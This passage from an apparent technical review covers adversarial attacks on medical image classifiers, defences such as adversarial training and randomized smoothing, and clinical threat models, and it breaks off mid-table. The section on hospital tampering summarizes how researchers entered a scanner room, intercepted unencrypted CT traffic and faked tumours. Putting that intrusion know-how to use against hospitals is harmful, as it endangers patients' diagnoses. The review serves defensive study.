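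These examples were all selected, so they do not show how often attention leaves the lesion. Measuring the share of attention inside the lesion's outline on every test image would show how often this happens. The examples also do not show whether the shift causes the wrong diagnosis. PGD changes the image in whatever way raises the loss, and attention may move as a side effect. One could test this by giving the network an attacked image while keeping the attention weights from the clean one. A correct diagnosis would then mean that the shift in attention had caused the error.

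Xu and colleagues also conclude that attention modules make a network more vulnerable. Their skin model lost more accuracy under attack than VGG19 and the ResNets, but those networks differ from it in other ways too. Only a comparison of the same network with and without the modules could support this conclusion.

### t-SNE plots of the melanoma model

A heat map shows one image at a time. To show a whole dataset, researchers often use t-SNE, a method that turns each image's long list of features into a point on a flat plot. It converts the distances between images into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves the points until neighbours on the plot match neighbours in the original features as closely as possible. Nearby points therefore tend to have similar features. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little, and both can change with the settings or the random starting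 positions.

Xu and colleagues made t-SNE plots for three layers of the skin model, using the training images as a fixed reference. On clean test images, the two classes lined up better with the matching training images in deeper layers, and accuracy rose from 77.6% (294 of 379 images) to 85.2% (323 images). A model that always predicted "benign" would get 304 right. After the test images were attacked with 60 PGD steps at 10/255, they landed among the training images of the opposite class in the deepest layer.

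Part of this result follows from the attack's success, because if a two-class model misclassifies every image, the features just before its last layer must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The layer-by-layer buildup of the change is more informative, and it fits the idea that a network amplifies many tiny pixel changes.

Xu and colleagues take the plots as a warning that adding layers may not help. But PGD optimizes the perturbation for its effect on the final output, so the largest change should appear near the end of a shallow network too. Their accuracy figures for ResNets of different depths are better evidence of whether adding layers helps.

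### Label co-occurrence on chest X-rays

For the chest model, Xu and colleagues examined the predicted labels instead of the features. They ran CheXNet on 22,433 test X-rays, with and without a four-step PGD attack at 4/255, and counted how often each pair of findings appeared on the same image. Under attack, the total for infiltration rose from 38,000 to 210,000. These must be counts of pairs, since a label cannot appear on more than 22,433 images. On average, the attacked model reported infiltration with about nine other findings per image, or about five if their diagram counts each pair twice.

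The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the diagram omits pairs that occur 3,000 times or fewer, which probably removes more from the clean total. Even if infiltration had 12 omitted partners with 3,000 occurrences each, its clean total would be only 74,000.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack tightens the correlation between labels and creates new connections. The counts alone do not show this, because even unrelated labels appear together more often when each becomes more common. If two unrelated findings each appear on 20% of images, they appear together on 4%. If an attack raises each to 60%, they appear together on 36%, nine times as often, though they are still unrelated. The attack's false alarms could explain most of the increase in the same way. A correlation coefficient for each pair would separate this effect from a real change in correlation.

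All of these maps, plots and counts come from undefended models. For the defended models, Xu and colleagues report only accuracy under attack and, for MPAdvT, flip probability. The maps and plots therefore do not show whether MPAdvT or MAAdvT keeps the model's attention on the lesion or keeps attacked images on the correct side of the boundary.

### Measures of class separation

Numbers are easier to compare across models than pictures. For two classes and a single feature, the Fisher ratio divides the squared distance between the class means by the sum of the class variances:

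F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

With many classes and features, researchers compare covariance matrices instead. *Neural Collapse* (2022) defines one matrix for the spread of images around their own class mean and another for the spread of the class means around the overall mean. It also describes a simpler check, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean and counts the errors.

The silhouette score works image by image. If a is an image's average distance to the other images of its class, and b is its average distance to the images of the nearest other class, the score is

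s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It runs from −1 to 1. A melanoma with an average distance of 2 to other melanomas and 5 to benign moles scores 0.6.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's features while the network stays fixed. Its accuracy measures how well a flat boundary separates the diagnoses using those features.

Similarity between layers is a different matter, because two layers can be alike without either separating the classes. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the features of two layers for the same images, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

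CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling all of a layer's features does not change it. Directions with a large spread count most, so two layers can score close to 1 and still differ in a faint but diagnostic detail.

### A Fisher ratio of 8 with almost every answer wrong

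A model's features can separate two classes well even when its answers are wrong. Suppose a network reduces each mole to a single feature, with a mean of −2 for benign moles and +2 for melanomas and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The model classifies a mole as malignant if the feature is above 0. The Fisher ratio is 4²/(1 + 1) = 8. The table compares three attacks on this model. The last column shows how well a new threshold could do if someone fitted it to the attacked images using their correct labels.

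| Attack | Benign mean | Melanoma mean | Fisher ratio | Balanced accuracy, trained threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +2 | 8 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Moves each class 1 towards the threshold | −1 | +1 | 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Swaps the class means | +2 | −2 | 8 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Adds 4 to every image | +2 | +6 | 8 | 51.1% | 97.7% |

The swap leaves the Fisher ratio at 8, but it makes the model misclassify every typical image. If we look only at the ratio, the swap seems harmless and the mild attack in the second row seems much worse. Adding 4 to every image also leaves the ratio at 8, but it makes the model call nearly every mole malignant.

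The other measures have the same weakness. A melanoma at its class mean has a silhouette score of about 0.8 before and after the swap, because the score depends on distances, not on which side of the threshold each class lies. With one feature, CKA is the squared correlation, so an attack that turned every value x into −x would leave a CKA of 1 between clean and attacked features. A linear probe trained on attacked images also scores 97.7% after the swap, but one trained on clean images scores 2.3%, the same as the model.

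A model used in a clinic keeps the decision boundary it learned in training, so separation needs to be paired with a measure that uses this boundary. The signed logit margin is one option, because it is negative whenever the prediction is wrong.

Whether a margin is large enough depends on how quickly the logits can change. Kanai and colleagues show that no perturbation within ε can change a correct answer if the clean margin is larger than (L + L_y) · ε. Here L_y is the largest rate at which the true class's logit can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and L is the largest such rate among all the logits. If both rates are 50 and ε is 8/255, an image needs a margin above 3.14 for this guarantee to hold. Doubling every logit doubles both the margins and the rates, so it doesn't make the model more robust.

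Distances between classes can also mislead because separation helps only if each class is compact, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. They call a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and R-clustered if images of the same class are never more than 2R apart. When r is larger than R, every image is closer to its own class than to any other, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image makes no mistakes. In CIFAR-10, the two closest classes are 0.211 apart in ℓ∞ distance between raw pixels. That is well above 8/255, or 0.031, but images of the same class can be as much as 1.0 apart, so the nearest training image often has the wrong label.

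### Detecting attacked images from their features

In the one-feature example, a melanoma that an attacker moves to −2 lies exactly where clean benign moles lie, so a detector can't distinguish it from them. Real networks have many features, so an attacked image can be on the wrong side of the boundary and still have features unlike those of any clean image. Suppose the mole model had a second feature that is close to 0 for clean images and doesn't affect the answer. If the attack also pushed this feature to 6, the model would make the same mistake, but a detector that checked the second feature would catch it.

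Ma and colleagues found that this happens with medical images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on two-class eye, chest and skin tasks and attacked the images the networks classified correctly. They then trained detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. One detector, a random forest, used the features from the penultimate layer directly. Another used kernel density, which is high when many training images of the same class have similar features. A third used local intrinsic dimensionality, which they estimated from the distances to an image's nearest neighbours in every layer. The table gives each detector's AUC for FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and for PGD.

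| Detector | Eye, FGSM | Eye, PGD | Chest, FGSM | Chest, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.942 | 0.995 | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.648 | 0.927 |

Ma and colleagues report that such detectors often score below 0.80 on everyday photographs against some of the same attacks. They attribute this to the network's deep feature maps, which for medical images are simple and active in only a small region, so changes elsewhere stand out. Photographs activate much more of the map, which hides the distortion.

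They also report that detectors trained on one attack recognise the others perfectly. That result is weaker than it looks because they trained and tested on the same images, changing only the attack, so a random forest could have memorised the clean images.

None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector can change the attack's objective to penalize unusual features. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks confined to diseased regions might fool both the network and the detector.

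Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska detect attacked images without training a detector. They add weak random noise to an image several times and flag the image if the model's output changes too much. Across three networks, four attacks and three types of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs), this flagged an average of 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. It also did better than a detector based on distances between deep features. The main figures cover only successful attacks. With failed attacks included, the method flagged 86.1% of attacked chest X-rays for a ResNet.

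A false-positive rate of 3.0% is high when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the method raises about 30 false alarms for each attack it catches.

The method works because random noise tends to push an attacked image back to its original class. This suggests that successful attacks on undefended networks move images into small regions that the network misclassifies. Ma and colleagues' plots support this, showing very sharp peaks in the loss around medical images. Adversarial training smooths the loss, so noise may reveal less about attacks on a defended model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska consider it impossible to craft an attack that adapts to their method, but they don't report trying. An obvious attack to try would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, as Athalye and colleagues did against defences that use randomness.

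### Nonrobust features in medical images

Small perturbations may succeed partly because networks learn nonrobust features, which predict the label on ordinary images but are easy to reverse. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether such patterns exist in five MedMNIST datasets, using a method that others had developed for everyday photographs:

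1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, choose a target class at random.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to make the network predict the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

To a doctor, the new training set looks like ordinary images with random labels. A tissue sample that still looks like muscle may be labelled "tumour". The visible signs of disease no longer predict the label, so the new network can learn only from the faint patterns that PGD added.

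The model trained on nonrobust features had a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on the unaltered test set of PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%. These results are strong evidence that nonrobust features carry diagnostic information.

Mouton and colleagues then tested how a network performs when it has to do without them. They trained networks with TRADES at 4/255 and compared these with ordinary networks on clean images, on the corrupted images of MedMNIST-C and under AutoAttack. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two datasets whose changes they highlight.

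| Dataset | Training | Clean | Damaged images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on clean PathMNIST images by 12.5 points and raised it on damaged ones by 20.9. Across the five datasets, the drop on clean images was between 2 and 12 points, and performance on damaged images improved on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. With a budget of 8/255, robust networks did slightly worse on clean images, but the pattern was the same.

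The relabelling experiment is more convincing than the explanation of this trade-off. TRADES may lower clean accuracy for other reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting every image and all its perturbations. The robust PathMNIST network also lost 18.6 points under AutoAttack, so it still used some nonrobust features.

The gain on damaged images may shrink in practice too. Mouton and colleagues did not compare adversarial training with ordinary data augmentation, which also helps on MedMNIST-C. They used images of only 32 × 32 pixels, in which many small signs of disease disappear. They reasonably suggest choosing the training method to suit the expected conditions. With adversarial training, a laboratory whose images all come from one well-maintained scanner would lose accuracy and gain little, while a network that handles images from many devices might benefit.

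### Dual batch normalisation

Han and colleagues tried to avoid this loss of clean accuracy, which they attribute partly to batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a feature's average over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. Attacked images have different feature statistics from clean ones, so the statistics used in a single layer have to be a compromise between the two.

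Their solution, which others had first used for everyday photographs, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers. Clean images pass through one set and attacked images through the other, while both share all the remaining weights. Training minimises the sum of the clean loss and the adversarial loss:

L(θ′, γ; x, y) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y)

Here θ′ stands for the shared weights, and γ and γ′ for the two sets of normalisation parameters. Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way, with ten PGD steps per attack.

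#### Diagnostic accuracy

With dual normalisation, the adversarially trained model matched the ordinary one on the two smaller datasets, where standard adversarial training had lowered the AUC. On lung CT images, the AUC was 0.955, against 0.952 for the ordinary model. On knee MRI scans, the three AUCs differed by at most 0.003. The chest X-ray results, which Han and colleagues list in the preprint's supplement, vary more:

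| Finding | Ordinary model, AUC | Dual normalisation, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| Edema | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| Effusion | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The averages are close, at 0.871 and 0.864, and none of the differences is statistically significant. But the test set had only 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted only p-values below 0.001 as significant, so this is weak evidence that the models are equally good. The model with dual normalisation found 57% of the pneumothorax cases and the ordinary model 71%, a gap that would matter to patients if it were real. These shares are close to 4/7 and 5/7, so the difference may come from a single patient. The published uncertainty is also hard to interpret, because for an enlarged heart the two models'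 95% intervals do not overlap, yet the p-value is 0.177.

A larger test used 22,433 X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 collection, none of which the models had seen in training. Dual normalisation did better than standard adversarial training and came close to the ordinary model, though it was slightly worse for enlarged hearts, edema and atelectasis. Han and colleagues also trained models on 1%, 10% and 100% of their chest X-rays. The AUC with dual normalisation generally kept rising as the training data increased, but with a single set of normalisation layers, the AUC for enlarged hearts, edema and pneumothorax was about the same at 100% as at 10%.

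Dual normalisation gets its clean accuracy from the layers for clean images and its robustness from the layers for attacked ones. When the researchers switched from one set to the other, the shape of the loss changed dramatically. A clinic cannot choose the right set for each image without a reliable way to detect attacks. If it always uses the clean layers, it may lose much of the protection against them. A fair test would measure clean and robust accuracy through the same set of layers.

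#### Similarity between layers

Han and colleagues used CKA to compare the features of different layers on the 202 chest X-rays. In the ordinary network, distant layers had fairly different features. After standard adversarial training, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, had almost the same features. The researchers suggest that the network had in effect become shallower, which might explain its lower accuracy. With dual normalisation, these layers again had almost the same features when attacked images passed through their own normalisation layers, but clean images produced a pattern like the ordinary network's.

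The first-layer filters also changed. Ordinary training produced the usual edge detectors, whereas adversarial training produced filters that respond to a single point and, at larger perturbation budgets, checkerboard patterns. The network therefore computes different features, but neither CKA nor a picture of the filters measures how well those features separate sick patients from healthy ones.

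#### How radiologists rated the saliency maps

Six radiologists rated how well saliency maps pointed to the disease, from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). They rated 100 images of each type. The table gives the average scores.

| Images | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
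| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, and extra variety in the training images does not explain all of it. One radiologist also gave maps from chest models trained with random noise scores of 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

The mathematics of the attack offers a partial explanation. For a single gradient step, the perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient, so it raises the loss by approximately

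ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

or ε times the sum of the absolute gradients of all pixels. Adversarial training penalises this sum, which favours maps with a few strong areas over maps full of faint speckle.

The ratings still call for some caution. According to the preprint, the six raters co-authored the study. Ordinary maps looked almost like noise, so a rater could probably guess which model had produced them. The raters did not agree completely, and one scored the ordinary knee maps higher (1.65) than those from standard adversarial training (1.05). Even the best average, 2.69, lies between "doubtful moderate-degree correlation" and "definite partial correlation" on the rating scale. A map that looks sensible may not improve a doctor's diagnosis, a question that Han and colleagues leave to future work.

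### Class separation after MART, MAAdvT and MPAdvT

Han and colleagues used standard adversarial training and their own variant. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of class separation in a diagnostic model after MAAdvT or MPAdvT. Several studies of other images come close:

- Kanai and colleagues include MART among the methods that left logit margins bunched near zero. This is the most direct evidence on misclassification-aware training, and it is unfavourable.
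- *DAFA* (2024) measured the spread within classes and the distances between class centres in the penultimate features of networks trained with TRADES.
- *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) studied class means in adversarially trained networks, for clean and attacked images separately.
- *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability* (2022) added a term to the adversarial loss that rewards compact, well-separated classes. Images of the same class became more similar and robustness improved, but too much weight on this term made performance worse.

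*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) measures how close attacked images lie to the wrongly predicted class. It divides their average distance to clean images of that class by the average distance between those clean images. In the one-feature example, the ratio is 1 after the swap because attacked melanomas are mixed in with clean benign moles. A much larger ratio would mean that the attacked images lie apart from the wrongly predicted class, as Ma and colleagues found.

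Any such measurement needs a strong attack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a large network trained with MART that kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under stronger attacks. Features measured under the weaker attack would have made the classes look better separated than they are in the worst case.

A study of the skin model could fill the gap as follows:

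1. Train the same network several times with ordinary training, standard adversarial training, MAAdvT and MPAdvT. Add a version of MPAdvT with a fixed budget, to isolate the effect of varying it.
2. Attack each test image with several strong attacks, and keep the perturbation that gives the lowest signed margin.
3. Compute the Fisher ratio and silhouette score of the penultimate features, for clean and attacked images separately.
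4. Train one linear probe on clean training images and another on attacked ones, and test both on attacked test images.
5. Report the margins and the sensitivity for each class, using the trained last layer.
6. Repeat the comparison for the images that the ordinary model misclassifies without an attack, since MAAdvT is supposed to help these most.

The combination of separation and correct answers would then distinguish cases that robust accuracy cannot:

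| Separation of attacked images | Answers from the trained boundary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly correct in both classes | The defence preserves the diagnosis |
| High | Mostly wrong in both classes | The attack has swapped the classes |
| High | Nearly all "benign" | The features are informative but the threshold is badly placed |
| Low | Nearly all "benign" | The model is close to a constant predictor |

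The 2016 test set has too few melanomas for this study. The much larger 2018 collection would give more precise estimates for each class.

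## Clinical consequences of adversarial errors

An adversarial error harms a patient only if someone alters the image, the model then gives a wrong answer, and a doctor or an insurer acts on it. Robust accuracy measures only the second of these steps. The other two depend on how hospitals handle their images and on who stands to gain from a wrong diagnosis.

### From the scanner to the report

A technician runs a CT or MRI scanner from a nearby computer, which sends the images to a central archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). A radiologist opens them on a workstation and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the points on this route where an attacker could alter a scan. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) adds two more, at the camera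 and at the insurer.

| Place | Access the attacker needs | Images within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | Physical access to the camera | Every picture it takes |
| Cable between scanner and archive | A short time in the scanner room | Every scan that crosses it |
| Archive server | A stolen password or a software flaw | Every stored scan |
| Radiologist's computer | Malware, for example from a phishing email | The scans opened there |
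| Claim sent to an insurer | None, if the attacker is the doctor who sends it | The images in the claim |

A hospital's scanner room can be easy to enter. With one hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could control the device from the waiting room, about 20 metres away, and they intercepted the scan of a medical dummy because the hospital's network carried it unencrypted. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

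An attacker also needs some knowledge of the model to add a small adversarial perturbation. Finlayson and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50 networks with 20-step PGD and a budget of 0.02, about 5/255. With access to the weights, they reduced accuracy to 0% on eye, chest and skin images. When they computed the perturbations on a separately trained network, accuracy was 0.01% on eye images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. In the second case the attacker still knew the architecture, which is plausible because many medical models start from the same few networks trained on ImageNet.

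Some attacks need only the model's output. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) allowed their attack to change a single pixel by any amount. Their search keeps 100 candidate changes and improves them over at most 100 rounds, so one image can take about 10,000 queries, which a hospital could notice or block.

The attack at the lens uses a patterned sticker that works on any image. Adding such a pattern digitally reduced the accuracy of the three ResNet-50 models to below 1% when the attacker had access to the weights, and to below 10% when the attacker did not. Patches cut from ordinary images of the target class left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the pattern matters as well as the area covered. Finlayson and colleagues did not test a physical sticker, which would be out of focus on a real lens.

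Hospitals can detect most of these changes without modifying the model. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a follow-up article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) propose storing a hash of each image when it is captured. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one pixel by one grey level changes it. Comparing the stored hash with the hash of the image the model receives would reveal tampering of any size, whereas adversarial training covers only small perturbations. The comparison would not reveal a sticker on the lens, because the image is already altered when the hash is computed. The standard file format for medical scans can already include a digital signature, which serves the same purpose, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive that used it.

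### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

The two papers led by Finlayson focus on financial motives for attacks. Medical fraud already costs the United States an estimated $250 billion a year, and much of it involves shaping records to suit an insurer's rules. In one case they cite, a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If insurers required a model to confirm that a mole needed removal, such a dermatologist would have a reason to attack the model.

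The hypothetical cases in the table come from Finlayson and colleagues and, for the last two rows, from Mirsky and colleagues.

| Who gains | Error they want | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist paid per procedure | Benign mole called malignant | Unnecessary surgery |
| Insurer obliged to cover eye surgery | Diabetic retinopathy called healthy | Untreated disease |
| Company testing a cancer drug | Tumour measured as smaller | Approval of a drug that may not work |
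| Person claiming disability benefits | Injury added to the person's own scan | Financial loss to the insurer |
| Enemy of a particular patient | Either direction | Needless treatment or untreated disease |

Adversarial noise lets a fraudster evade checks that would catch a much simpler fraud, such as submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma. According to the 2018 paper, retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer can check whether an image matches the patient's earlier ones or whether the same doctor has submitted it before. A slightly perturbed image of the right patient passes these checks. A careful fraudster would also choose borderline cases, where a human reviewer could not say with confidence that the model was wrong.

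### Are such attacks likely?

No one had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care by March 2019, according to the *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues. Two years later, a paper on mammograms still described such attacks as an emerging concern. The hospital break-in above was an authorised test, and no patient's diagnosis depended on it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because a change too small to see would probably go undetected in an archive without hashes or signatures.

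There are better reasons to expect few attacks. Cruder fraud works well: a dishonest clinic can bill for a more expensive service than it provided. Someone who has broken into a hospital archive can hold the data to ransom without knowing anything about a model, or can paint in a tumour. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, a 2023 workshop paper by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has a particular hospital's model and data.

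This last objection applies more to outsiders than to insiders. A doctor who submits images to an insurer's model already has the images and may learn from each accepted or rejected claim. Fraud of this kind seems the most plausible attack, but it requires insurers to let a model decide claims from images. That was a prediction in 2018, and by 2019 Finlayson and colleagues reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images as proof.

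They also take the argument for waiting seriously. Rules written too early may address the wrong threat, and keeping a useful model out of clinics until it resists every attack could harm more patients than the attacks would. They prefer modest steps such as hashes, which seems right because little is lost if no attack ever comes.

### Do radiologists notice altered images?

The two studies that tested this used visible edits to the anatomy rather than faint noise. A melanoma still looks like a melanoma after an attack at 4/255, so a doctor who examines the image can overrule the model. But if an attacker erases a tumour from the image, the doctor cannot see it either and is likely to make the same mistake as the model. Adversarial training with a small budget does not protect against such edits, because they far exceed it.

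Mirsky and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real images. Their program cuts a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 points out of a lung CT scan and blanks the central 16 × 16 × 16. A version of the network trained on large nodules fills the gap with a tumour, while a version trained on tiny benign nodules fills it with healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

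Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing that any were fake. Thirty scans had a cancerous tumour added, 30 had one removed and 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with an added tumour and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with a tumour removed. They read the genuine scans almost perfectly, so poor reading does not explain the errors. A prize-winning screening network did no better, misclassifying all 30 scans with an added tumour and 26 of the 30 with a tumour removed.

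After learning about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans. Added cancers still fooled them 70% of the time and removed cancers 90% of the time, according to the detailed results (the paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%). These rates are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. Simple copying and pasting was much easier to spot. One of the radiologists identified all ten scans with a pasted tumour, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

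Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast imaging specialists whether each of 436 mammograms was real. Half were fakes in which a neural network had added or removed cancerous tissue. The specialists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences shown, and judged 440 new images.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified, before | Fakes identified, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
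|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The training clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 found more fakes afterwards but also rejected more real images, and Reader 5 got worse at finding fakes. Even Reader 4's results would be hard to use in a clinic, where nearly all images are genuine. Failing to recognise 5% of real images as real would lead to about 50 unnecessary checks per 1,000 mammograms.

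Neither study shows how doctors respond to small perturbations. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch the resulting errors easily, because the model's answer would contradict the image. That is reasonable for an obvious tumour but much less so for a borderline mole. It also assumes that a doctor looks at the image, which IDx-DR does not require. An experiment could show doctors perturbed images with the model's wrong answers and count how often the doctors accept those answers.

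### Missed disease and false alarms

A single attack success rate can hide whether an attack causes false negatives or false positives. In the mammogram study, the edits fooled the diagnostic model on 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The rate was 95.5% for cancers (42 of 44) and 65.5% for negative images (209 of 319). The combined rate is close to the rate for negative images because most of the images were negative.

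False alarms and missed cancers both do harm. The radiologists in the CT study judged that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and that a third called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A missed cancer, however, may go untreated until it is too late, so doctors usually accept several false alarms to avoid missing one cancer.

Suppose we test two models on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and each model makes 150 errors under attack. The table weights each missed patient the same as ten false alarms. It also includes two models that don't use the image.

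| | Model A | Model B | Always "healthy" | Always "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 60 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms | 90 | 140 | 0 | 900 |
| Robust accuracy | 85% | 85% | 90% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Specificity | 90% | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Total cost | 690 | 240 | 1,000 | 900 |

Models A and B have the same robust accuracy, but if a miss is as harmful as ten false alarms, A's errors do almost three times as much harm. The model that labels every image healthy has the highest accuracy and does the most harm. If a miss is as harmful as c false alarms, the total harm is 60c + 90 for A and 10c + 140 for B, so B is better whenever c is above 1.

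Misclassification-aware training does not account for this difference. Image B, the misclassified mole in the earlier example, has a weight 1 − p_y(x) of 0.7 and a MAAdvT loss of 2.840 whether it is a melanoma or benign, because the formula does not depend on which class is dangerous. If a change to the network swapped the probabilities of a melanoma and a benign mole, the total loss would stay the same. Multiplying each image's loss by the severity of the error would raise image B's loss tenfold, to 28.40, if it is a melanoma.

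#### Moving the threshold

A developer can also change the model's decision rule without changing its training. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* describes the standard rule of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost. If p is the probability of disease and a missed case counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost is 10p for answering "healthy" and 1 − p for answering "ill". The model should therefore answer "ill" whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.091, instead of 0.5.

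Lowering the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide disease but easier to cause false alarms. The table shows how far the attacker must move the logit in each case.

| Patient | Clean probability of disease | Shift needed, threshold 0.5 | Shift needed, threshold 0.091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.71 |
| Healthy | 0.03 | 3.48 | 1.17 |

In the linear model from the first section, an attack at 4/255 moved the logit by 2.36. That is enough to hide the disease at the ordinary threshold but not at the lower one, and to cause the false alarm only at the lower one. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the model more robust, but it makes the likely errors less harmful. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) points out that an attacker can aim to raise the average harm of the errors instead of their number, so a tester should try both kinds of attack.

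### Training with unequal costs

Several groups have trained models to treat some errors as more serious than others. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021) notes that few studies had combined cost-sensitive learning with adversarial training, and gives the standard example of a serious error, declaring a cancer patient healthy. The most useful medical test is in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), where Xin, Chen and colleagues classified skin lesions from the HAM10k collection as benign or malignant and weighted a missed malignancy ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

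They used randomised smoothing, which differs from MAAdvT and MPAdvT in that it gives a guarantee. The model classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies of a malignant lesion come out as malignant, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.64. To guarantee the answer up to a size of 0.5, the model must classify more than 84% of the copies correctly. In practice p is itself an estimate, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

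The table shows results for ordinary smoothing methods, the same methods with extra weight on malignant images, and the researchers' method, Margin-CS. SmoothAdv is a form of adversarial training for smoothed models. The last column gives the share of malignant lesions that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under perturbations up to a size of 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Malignant lesions guaranteed |
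|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Random noise, weighted | 80.5% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| SmoothAdv | 82.6% | 17.8% | 11.4% |
| SmoothAdv, weighted | 81.8% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| SmoothMix, weighted | 81.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
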